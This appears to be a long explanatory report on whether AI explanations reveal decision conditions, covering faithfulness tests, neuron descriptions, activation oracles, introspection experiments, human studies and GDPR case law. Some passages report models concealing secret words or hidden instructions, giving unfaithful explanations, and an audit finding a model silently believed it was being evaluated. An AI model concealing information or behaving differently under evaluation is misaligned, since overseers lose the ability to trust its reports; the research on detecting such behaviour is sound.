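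Hint tests become less informative as models improve because they depend on the hint changing the answer. Suppose researchers add hints to 1,000 questions. If 300 of a model's answers change and its explanations cite the hint in half of those cases, the margin of error on that 50% rate is about 6 percentage points. If only ten of a stronger model's answers change, the margin on the same rate is about 31 points, too wide to show much. The stronger model's explanations may be no more faithful, but researchers have fewer cases in which to detect unfaithful ones.

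Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They quote Anthropic's statement in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that the company had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Simulatability tests avoid the problem because even a perfect model should decide differently when relevant facts change. Researchers can still use hints to check for a particular influence they suspect.

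### Why a helpful explanation can miss the boundary

The positive results seem to conflict with the finding that models can't locate their own boundaries. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues mapped those boundaries using two of the same subjects, income and heart disease. When they asked models for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, most of the answers were invalid.

In a simulatability test, the researchers choose the second case and the observer only has to say yes or no, which is often possible without knowing exactly where the decision changes. In the boundary test, the model had to choose one case out of almost 2,000 and be right about the decision there. The steps between cases were also much larger in the simulatability test than on the boundary maps. Mayne, Kang and colleagues grouped numbers into broad bands, so everyone from 25 to 54 counted as the same age in their income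 data.

A typical explanation contains information that helps with the easier task. In one example, a model predicted that an employee would stay. The explanation listed low pay and a junior job as reasons she might leave, and a short commute and no overtime as reasons she might stay. A reader learns which features matter and in which direction, but not how much overtime would change the prediction.

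Explanations also help observers see when a decision won't change. When a model made the same decision in both cases in a pair, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time. With explanations, they did so 12% to 20% of the time. For the predictor Qwen 3 32B, the rate fell from 38.8% to 20.4%. If decisions stayed the same in about 65% of pairs, that reduction would account for the predictor's entire gain of 11.9 points. An observer can learn that a feature is unimportant without learning where the boundary is.

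The lender's grid shows how far apart the two results can be. Suppose the lender explains that it approves applicants with high income and low debt, and a reader takes "high" to mean at least 6 and "low" to mean at most 5. The reader then predicts 91 of the 100 decisions correctly, compared with 72 without the explanation. This is a normalised gain of 0.68, far above that of any model Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested.

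But the errors are concentrated at the boundary. The reader is right about 82 of the 85 applicants who are further away, but only nine of the 15 next to it. The explanation suggests that the refused applicant with income 5 and debt 4 would be approved with one more unit of income, but the lender would refuse that applicant again.

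## Checking descriptions against a model's internal activity

A description can predict every tested decision and still be wrong about how the model decides, as with the lender that looks applicants up in a stored list.

Suppose two lenders' models read scanned application forms, and staff have stamped "eligible" on every form where income exceeds debt by at least 3. One model subtracts debt from income, and the other checks for the stamp. The description "approves if income minus debt is at least 3" correctly predicts both models' decisions on every past form. But if a clerk mistakenly stamps the form of an applicant below that threshold, the second model approves the applicant, contrary to the description.

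Anyone who suspected that the model relied on the stamp could test this by changing the stamp on a form. Looking inside the model might reveal the problem even to someone who didn't suspect it. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. If altering the activations that represent the stamp reverses the decision, and altering those that represent debt doesn't change it, the model relies on the stamp. However, it is difficult to find out what the activations represent.

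### Describing one unit at a time

Feature visualisation uses pictures to show what activates a unit. For language models, Bills and colleagues (2023) automated a written equivalent in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, where GPT-4 described the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL:

1. A program collects passages that activate a neuron strongly and records the activation at each word.
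2. A language model reads the passages and activations and writes a short description, such as "city names".
3. A simulator, which is also a language model, sees only the description and some further text. It predicts how strongly the neuron will activate at each word.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match.

For example, suppose a neuron activates equally at "Tokyo" and "Paris" in "I flew from Tokyo to Paris on Monday", and nowhere else. The description "city names" would score 1. "Asian cities" would still score 0.65, even though the simulator would predict activation only at "Tokyo". A description can therefore score fairly well while missing half of the words that activate the neuron.

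The score also doesn't show whether the neuron affects what the model does. Huang and colleagues (2023) tested both points in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether a neuron activated on all the inputs that fitted its description and on no others. They also altered the neuron's activation to see whether the model's output changed as the description implied. Even the descriptions to which GPT-4's method assigned the highest confidence had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

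One reason may be that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers now describe features found by a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations h as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

*h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …*

Each d is a feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Almost all the f's are zero for any one word, so ideally each feature has a single meaning.

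Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used a dictionary of about 131,000 features for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted a feature into a copy of the model as if it were a word in the prompt, and trained the copy to produce the feature's description. They trained other models to do the same and tested them all on 1,550 new features. A language model rated how similar each answer was to a reference description, and a simulator used the answer to predict the feature's activations, which were then correlated with the actual ones. The last column shows the same correlation for a harder task, describing a layer's whole activation at one word.

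| Source of the description | Similarity to reference | Correlation, single features | Correlation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to describe itself | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, a close relative | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after matching its activations to the target's | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without matching | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
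| Qwen3 8B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Reference descriptions | 1 | 0.43 | – |

The trained copy's descriptions predicted activations slightly better than the reference descriptions it had learned from. But a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in a feature's activation, so even the best descriptions leave out most of what determines when a feature is active.

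Li and colleagues' table supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that models have privileged access to their own internals. Models seem to describe a target's features better when their activations are similar to the target's, as a closely related model's can be. Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's features as well as Llama 3.1 8B did, and the 70-billion-parameter model improved greatly once the researchers had matched its activations to the target's. Every model in the comparison also received the activations directly, so none had information that the others lacked.

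Similar activations reduce the amount of training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, compared with 24% to 66% for Qwen3 8B.

### Why a list of features is not a decision condition

Even if researchers found two features in a lender's network and described them perfectly as "applicant's income" and "applicant's debt", they wouldn't know which combinations of income and debt the lender approves. The network might also represent debt without using it in its decisions.

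A decision condition must also specify which features affect the decision, how they combine, and where the decision changes. Pres and colleagues draw a related distinction between descriptions of a model's internal mechanisms, such as "This feature activates on [class of inputs]", and descriptions of its behaviour, such as "I would refuse x₁ but not x₂." Only the second kind places two inputs on opposite sides of a boundary.

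Activation patching can test whether particular activations affect a model's decision. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some of the activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. For the refused applicant with income 5 and debt 4, they could replace the activations that represent income with those from an applicant with income 7. If the lender's model now approves, those activations affect the decision. If activations from an applicant with income 6 aren't enough, the boundary at debt 4 lies between incomes 6 and 7. Repeating this would trace the whole boundary, but changing the numbers on the form would be easier. Unlike changing the form, though, patching can distinguish a model that subtracts debt from income from one that relies on a stamp.

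Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the results of such experiments. For instance, the target model Qwen3 8B completes "Paris is the capital of" with some activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of", and the trained model predicts what happens to the answer. After training, Qwen3 8B predicted the exact result of experiments on itself 64% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B predicted it for Qwen 54% of the time. Without training, Qwen was right 5% of the time.

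The experiment that came closest to testing a decision boundary used multiple-choice questions that ended in a hint, such as "Hint: A". Models had to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. The trained Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time, the trained Llama 58% and the untrained Qwen 9%.

*Would this change your answer?* found no such advantage for self-explanation, but the task may explain the difference. A copy of Qwen can work out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, while Llama would often choose a different option. Self-prediction of this kind is useful, but it relies on running the same process again, which a model can do without being able to describe that process.

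### Models that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on about a million examples. The examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a text was positive, and exercises in predicting the words before or after the ones that produced the activations.

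To ask a question, researchers write a prompt with a placeholder for each activation and add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at that position:

*h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖*

The double bars stand for a vector's length. The formula scales v to the same length as h, so that activations from different layers have a similar influence.

The researchers tested the oracles on three tasks in which models concealed information. In one, the outputs of twenty models hinted at a secret word but never included it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that inspects a model's internals. In another, models followed hidden instructions without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Simpler methods that only prompt the model matched or beat the oracle on one of the three tasks.

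These tests have clear right answers, but the answers are facts or instructions rather than decision boundaries. For example, when the researchers examined models trained to give bad advice, the oracle typically helped an investigator identify the subject of the advice, such as risky finance. Knowing the subject doesn't show which questions would get bad advice.

A major objection to such tools is that they may reconstruct the input from the activations and then answer from the reconstruction, which researchers call text inversion. An oracle given activations from the lender's model might recover "income 5, debt 4" and add that the model refused because the applicant's income was low. Anyone who read the form could have guessed that, and would have guessed the same whether the model subtracted debt from income or looked for a stamp.

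To rule out text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues used a test that earlier critics had designed. They trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then took activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. The prompt didn't mention Maria Silva's favourite food, for example, so an oracle could get it only from what the model had learned. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Oracles can therefore read some information that isn't in the input, but they are often wrong. They also rarely express uncertainty, because their training didn't teach them to.

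*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate, because an oracle that only reconstructs the text could score as well as one that reads the model's state. The paper proposes using better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, and text that the target model wrote. According to the paper, the largest future gains are likely to come from a better training task.

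In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Both are trained to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

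This training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as it went on. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they indicated that the model sometimes believed, without saying so, that it was being evaluated. The researchers corroborated their audit findings with independent methods. Such checks are necessary because a description could also help to rebuild an activation by restating the input.

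### Inserting a concept and asking the model

Oracles depend on researchers to extract the activations. A model that could observe its own activity might describe it without help. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by changing a model's activity and asking whether it noticed:

1. Record the model's activations for "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a pattern that represents bread.
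2. Tell the model that researchers can insert "thoughts" into its activity.
3. Add the pattern to one layer's activations while asking whether the model detects an inserted thought and what it is about.
4. Repeat the question with nothing inserted, to measure false alarms.

The researchers know which concept they inserted, so they can check the model's answer. The model also has to report an inserted thought before it mentions the concept, so it can't read the concept in its own reply. With the best layer and insertion strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. Anthropic's released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials.

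Other researchers repeated the experiment on open models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) inserted 821 concepts into two of the largest. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* studied the smaller Gemma 3 27B. The settings differ, so the rows in the table are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Noticed an insertion | Noticed and named it | False alarms |
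|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3 235B, best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B with its refusal mechanism disabled | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before training as an assistant | About 40% | – | 42.3% |

The last row shows why false alarms matter. That version of Gemma reported an insertion about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its reports gave no information about whether one was present. Some of the zero false-alarm rates come from few trials. A model that gives false alarms 9% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of giving none in 30 trials.

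The models detected inserted concepts much more often than they could name them. When Qwen3 235B named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partly recognised the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to the right answer, but Lederman and Mahowald found no such relation. They argue that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

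*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found a mechanism in Gemma that fits this account. By default, certain features make the model answer that it has detected nothing. Many different inserted patterns activate earlier features that suppress this default. Naming the concept that a pattern represents relies mostly on separate features in later layers. The mechanism appears only after training that teaches the model to prefer some answers over others.

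### Explanations that don't require introspection

Inserting a pattern might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey had checked this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the insertion didn't produce more yeses. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original. In one setting, Qwen agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was inserting thoughts into a cow. It reported inserted thoughts more often than either, so a bias towards yes doesn't fully explain those reports. But when the pattern was inserted in many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an insertion as to say that it had received one itself.

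*Introspection or entropy* argues that counting "yes" answers can hide the bias. A model gives each possible answer a score, and the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" determines how likely each is. If an insertion moves this gap from −10 to −5, the chance of a "yes" rises from about 0.005% to 0.7%. The output is still almost always "no", even though the insertion had a large effect on the scores.

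The post therefore compares the scores directly across 14 open models. On average, insertions moved the scores towards yes by about as much for "Is the Earth flat?" as for the question about inserted thoughts, although individual models differed widely in both directions. When the question named a particular concept, inserting that concept had no more effect than inserting an unrelated one. The post suggests that insertions mainly make models less certain of the answers they would otherwise have given.

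In reply, a researcher who had worked on *Latent Introspection* (2026) pointed out that the post's experiment kept the insertion active while the model answered, which could push the model towards both "yes" and the concept's name. *Latent Introspection* inserts concepts only while Qwen 32B processes the text before the question. When the prompt included accurate information about introspection, the model detected 39.9% of insertions, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%.

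The model's answers in that experiment also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been inserted. That is far less than the 3.17 bits needed for perfect identification, but a general bias towards answering yes couldn't have produced any information about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen3 235B named concepts much less often when the insertion stopped before the answer, so this ability may depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

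Another objection is that a model could notice something unusual without monitoring its own activity. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models couldn't reliably tell changes to their activations from changes to their input. They also re-examined a test in which models predict labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well, so a model could succeed on the test without privileged access to its activations.

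In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (December 2026) reproduced the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested several alternative explanations. The results were "fairly messy". Models' tendency to deny having mental states complicated their answers, and factors other than introspection could account for much of the apparent success. Shiller doesn't rule introspection out. Companies don't give outsiders access to the activations of the most promising models, so Shiller leaves it to researchers at those companies to show that their models are different.

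The best results show that some reports depend on a model's internal state, but they don't establish that the model represents that state as its own. Lindsey also says the experiments didn't test this directly.

### From noticing a concept to knowing a condition

Even if models could reliably detect inserted concepts, that would be little evidence that they can describe their decision boundaries. An inserted concept temporarily disturbs a model's activity, while a decision condition is a lasting pattern in how the model responds to different inputs. The lender's model could detect a disturbance in its activity without being able to report how much income an applicant needs. Most of the models in these experiments couldn't reliably name the inserted concept either.

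Another of Lindsey's experiments is more relevant because the researchers asked a model about something it had just done. They made Claude Opus 4.1 appear to have answered with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. Normally the model said the word was an accident. If the researchers had inserted the concept of bread into its activity before the word appeared, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. Inserting the concept afterwards didn't have the same effect.

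The model therefore seems to use a record of its earlier activity to judge whether an answer was its own. But when it accepted the word, it also invented a plausible reason why bread had come to mind. Its reply about whether the answer was intentional would therefore depend on its internal state, even though its explanation was made up.

Training can make detection much more reliable without giving a model broader self-knowledge. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small open model until it detected every inserted concept and named 84% of them. Training it only to detect concepts did little to improve its naming, and neither kind of training did much to improve its control over which concepts were active. A model trained to report insertions would therefore probably need separate training to report the conditions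 that determine its decisions.

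## Whether people can understand and use machine-written conditions

An accurate decision condition is useful only if people apply it correctly. The condition "Approves if income is at least 8 and debt at most 5" is easy to apply to one applicant, but other conditions are longer, use unfamiliar terms or leave many cases undecided. Experiments with people have given mixed results, partly because they test different skills.

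### Predicting decisions from rules

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the if-then rules from Anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions and then predicted its decisions on ten new cases. They did this again after seeing one explanation and again after a second. Each student worked with rules for one dataset and with LIME's weights for another. They answered only if they were very confident, and otherwise chose "I don't know".

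The table covers two kinds of model, one predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 and the other whether released prisoners would be rearrested. The figures in the "right overall" columns are the share of cases answered multiplied by the share of those answers that were right.

| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Right when answered | Right overall | Rearrest: answered | Right when answered | Right overall |
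|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 54.8% | 43.6% | 63.5% | 83.1% | 52.8% |
| One from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 60.9% | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54.3% |
| One rule | 43.1% | 100% | 43.1% | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24.1% |
| Two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 70.6% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| Two rules | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54.5% | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43.5% |

After seeing one rule, students were almost always right when they answered, but they answered less than half the time. On the income data, they took 13 seconds per prediction, compared with 28.5 seconds after seeing one LIME explanation. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred the rules.

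However, one rule didn't raise the number of decisions students predicted correctly, which hardly changed for income and fell by more than half for rearrest. For income, the rule eliminated wrong answers, which had made up 36% of all cases. So the students mainly learned when not to answer. That would help a loan officer who can pass uncertain cases to a colleague, but not an applicant whose case no rule covers.

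In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked undergraduates who had studied computer science or statistics to predict a model's decisions on the same cases before and after seeing explanations. Participants had to answer every time. They made 2,166 predictions in total. The model got half the cases wrong, so participants couldn't succeed by working out the true answer themselves.

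The study compared LIME, Anchors, prototypes, decision-boundary explanations, and a combination of all four. Prototypes show the stored example most similar to the input. Decision-boundary explanations change the input step by step until the decision reverses. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. Its last two columns regroup the same responses by whether participants predicted decisions on new cases or on altered versions of a case they had seen.

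| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | New cases | Altered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these 20 changes, LIME on income data and prototypes on altered cases, were statistically significant. About one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no explanation had any effect. The margins of error were 8 to 13 points, so the study can't rule out modest benefits from the other methods. The prototype explanations came from a network designed to decide by comparing inputs with prototypes, so their result doesn't show that prototypes can explain an ordinary network.

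The lender's grid shows how Anchors could do well in one study and have no clear effect in the other. Readers who answer only when the rule "refuses if income is at most 7 and debt at least 4" applies are right about 48 of the 49 applicants it covers. If they have to answer for all 100 applicants and guess "approve" for the rest, they are right about 75, three more than if they always predicted refusal.

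One of Hase and Bansal's examples has the same gap. A model judged a film review positive, and the Anchors rule gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that decision. In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words changed. The rule no longer applied, so it gave no information about whether the decision would change, which it did. Across all methods, only seven of 13 responses to this example were right after participants had read the explanations.

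Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision. The combination was among the highest rated, although it didn't clearly improve predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better after explanations they rated highly. Similarly, Hong and Roth's participants became more confident without becoming much more accurate.

### What makes a list of rules slow to use

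A longer list of rules can cover cases that one short rule misses, but people then have to find and combine the right parts. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how different kinds of complexity affect how well people do this. They invented rules for recommending meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. In one rule, "rainy and grumpy or calm" led to "dairy or vegetables".

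The researchers recruited 900 online workers and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take unusually long breaks. They varied the number of rules, the length of each rule's output, how often terms recurred, and how many new concepts the rules contained. A new concept was a combination of conditions that the reader had to work out before applying a rule. The researchers named the combination in some lists and spelled it out each time in others.

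New concepts slowed people down the most, by about six seconds each. Each extra line added about one second, and each extra term in the output added about two. Repeating terms had no clear effect. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination instead of defining a name for it. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the list harder to scan.

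The seven rules of the lender's model become one line if the reader first learns a term such as "spare income" for income minus debt. Based on the figures above, removing six lines would save six or seven seconds and learning the term would take about six, so the short version would hardly be faster. This estimate is rough, since most adults already know how to subtract. The term would clearly be worth learning if it replaced the 97 rules needed for incomes and debts up to 100.

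None of these kinds of complexity clearly reduced accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty probably slowed them down instead. The study also excluded people who failed the practice questions, so the results describe readers who could already use such rules. Less able or less patient readers might make more mistakes as the list grows.

The type of question did affect accuracy. In some questions, people chose a recommendation. In others, one fact was changed and people judged whether a given recommendation would go from right to wrong or the reverse. People were slower and less accurate on the questions about a change in all six experiments, perhaps partly because they had to apply the rules twice. But an applicant has to do the same to find out whether paying off some debt would help.

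### Checking a condition against every case

Auditing a condition is harder than predicting one decision, because the auditor must make sure that nothing the condition permits is harmful. Engineers often write conditions for robots in formal logic, which is precise enough for a computer to check. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can check these conditions too. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions with time limits, such as "reach the flag at some point in the first 20 steps".

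They first looked for evidence that such conditions are easy to understand. Of 25 papers that claimed formal logic is easy to understand, none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's authors.

In one experiment, 62 adults looked at maps for a game of capture the flag. Each map came with a specification, a set of conditions that the robot's path had to meet. The specifications appeared as logical formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants decided whether every path that met the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no such path existed. Each person judged 30 cases and received extra pay for correct answers.

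On average, people were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have been right about half the time.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, but the longest had only 49 symbols, and real robots need much longer ones.

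Participants who were more familiar with formal methods were only slightly more accurate (the correlation was 0.28). The 13 participants who were most familiar with them were very confident, and just as confident when wrong as when right. The others were slightly more confident when right, but the difference was too small to help anyone judge whether to trust their answers.

Most mistakes were dangerous ones, in which people thought a specification guaranteed a win when it allowed a loss. People were usually wrong about specifications that allowed a loss, though they were usually right about those that guaranteed a win. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning path. That is enough to show that the robot can win, but to show that it always wins, a person must rule out every losing path.

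A follow-up, *STL*, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 people for a similar game with only two possible answers. Some participants had to draw three winning paths before answering that a specification guaranteed a win, or one losing path before answering that it didn't. For some of them, the program also checked that each path met the specification.

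| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences in accuracy between them weren't significant. These figures leave out eight people who gave up. Without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification they were supposed to follow. People who wrongly approved a specification that allowed a loss had often still drawn paths that followed that specification.

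Some participants said they had trouble with conditions nested inside other conditions. The hardest question, which 32% got right, contained a negation, but people did about as well as usual on other questions with negations. The study therefore doesn't establish which features of a condition cause mistakes.

One participant used a better strategy, imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to lose. The same idea works on the lender's grid. Suppose an auditor checks the claim that the lender approves everyone with income at least 7 and debt at most 5. The claim is wrong about only one of the 20 applicants it covers, so an auditor who tries ten of them at random has a 50% chance of missing the error. Trying the weakest applicant the claim covers, with income 7 and debt 5, reveals the error immediately. Hurley and colleagues suggest that tools could generate such borderline cases automatically.

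### Learning when to rely on a system

People who work with an AI system may not need its decision conditions. They need to know when it is more reliable than they are, which is also a condition on the input. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a system that finds such conditions and teaches them. Their main test was spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs from cars:

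1. Researchers record people's answers with and without the AI system's help, to learn where people rely on it and where they are right without it.
2. A program represents each photograph as a list of numbers, so that photographs with similar content are close together.
3. It searches for groups of nearby photographs where people would make fewer mistakes if they relied on the AI system more, or less, than they do.
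4. A language model reads captions from inside and outside a group and describes what sets the group apart.
5. The program finds the photograph outside the group that fits the description best and the one inside that fits it worst. The language model revises the description to deal with both, and the step repeats.

The fifth step helps narrow descriptions that are too broad. In one example, the first description of a group covered highways at night in any weather. It left out that the roads were empty, because captions mention cars only when cars are present. A busy city street at night served as a counterexample, and the final description specified an uncongested highway. In a separate test on photographs of apples, the language model wrote "fruit" when it saw only examples from the group and "apple" when it also saw examples from outside it.

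The system teaches a condition by asking the user to judge a photograph from the group and then telling them whether they and the AI system were right. It then shows the description, how accurate people and the AI system are on that group, and more photographs from it.

Each version of the experiment had 50 participants. Participants who had the AI system's help but no lessons got 77.2% right, slightly less than the system's 79.0% on its own. Those who took the lessons got 82.6%, a statistically significant improvement.

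It is less clear that the written conditions caused this improvement. Another group saw no descriptions but practised with feedback on photographs chosen by an older method, and scored 80.4%. The difference between 80.4% and 82.6% is well within the margin of error, so much of the benefit may have come from practice with feedback.

Reminding people of the conditions didn't help either. When the program also displayed the relevant description and a recommendation during the test, participants who had taken the lessons accepted the AI system's answer in 66.5% of cases, compared with 25.5% without the reminders, but their accuracy was no better, at 79.9%.

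In a second task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which also gave a one-sentence explanation of each answer. They got 75.0% right without lessons and 74.4% with them. Mozannar and colleagues think the explanations may have made the lessons less useful, because they sometimes showed that GPT-3.5 couldn't determine the answer. But everyone saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped. GPT-3.5 was also much more accurate than people on these questions (72.9% against 52.8%), so relying on it was usually a good policy.

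Mozannar and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions because people had struggled to do so. In the team's earlier study, only half of the participants accurately described the groups they saw, and those who did performed better.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) trained a network to detect objects in photographs, then used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to sort its errors into groups that seemed to have something in common. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, some of which were just random errors, and described where the network did badly, for example on "broccoli on pizza".

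The researchers then tested the descriptions on other photographs. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Students' descriptions were correct 35% of the time when they had seen random errors, 49% with PlaneSpot's groups and 73% with Domino's. Only Domino's improvement over random errors was statistically significant.

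Descriptions that fitted the photographs well were no more likely to be correct. Among descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithms group photographs. Suppose a network misses the stop sign in 20 of 200 snowy photographs. An algorithm that looks for errors may put those 20 together, and anyone who sees them will conclude that the network fails in snow. But the network is right about 90% of snowy photographs, which may be no worse than usual.

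People also inferred different conditions from the same photographs. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the algorithms' groups and all different for 30%. A team that acts on one person's description could collect more photographs of snow when the problem is something else.

### Concepts that people have no words for

Every study described so far used conditions made of familiar things, such as income or empty roads. A system may also rely on a pattern that nobody has named. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such patterns in AlphaZero, which learned to play chess far better than any person by playing against itself. They developed a method to extract new chess concepts from the system and find positions that illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions, and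 all four got better at solving them.

This is evidence that people can learn some machine concepts that are new to them. However, top grandmasters are exceptionally good at recognising chess patterns, so other people might find the concepts much harder to learn. Solving the positions also doesn't require putting a concept into words, and neither did matching photographs in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. A person who recognises a pattern can predict decisions that depend on it, but without a description of the pattern they would find it hard to contest such a decision or write a regulation about the pattern.

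A new word might fill the gap. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes a way to teach one to a language model. Researchers add a word to the model's vocabulary and collect examples of the behaviour it should name. They then adjust only the list of numbers that represents the word, until requests that use the word produce the behaviour. In one experiment, they gave Gemma 3 4B a word for single-sentence answers.

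The researchers then asked the model what the word meant. Its list of ten synonyms included "lack", which to most people has little to do with single-sentence answers. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* calls words like this "machine-only synonyms" because they influence the model as a synonym would but make no sense to people. A description that used one could be faithful without being plausible.

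Automated tests such as the one in *Pando* might not detect this problem. A rule containing "lack" could get a high score even though no person could apply it, if the language model that wrote the rule and the one that applied it both used the word in the same unusual sense.

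## Explanations required and given in deployed systems

People who are refused a loan need an explanation they can understand. In Europe and the United States, the law entitles many of them to an explanation, and courts and regulators have begun to specify what it must contain.

### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was actually good.

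An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by failing to give the customer either "meaningful information about the logic involved" or an adequate reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the company had to tell her.

The Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the answer. A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. (The lender's rule is unusual in that the formula is also a readable explanation.)

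The Court added that it could be appropriate to give people a counterfactual explanation, which tells them the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. For example, the lender could tell the refused applicant with income 5 and debt 4 that an income of 7 or a debt of 2 would have led to approval. But the Court offered this as one suitable way to explain a decision, and its summary does not require the change to be the smallest possible. A company might therefore cite a larger change than necessary, such as income 10 and debt 1.

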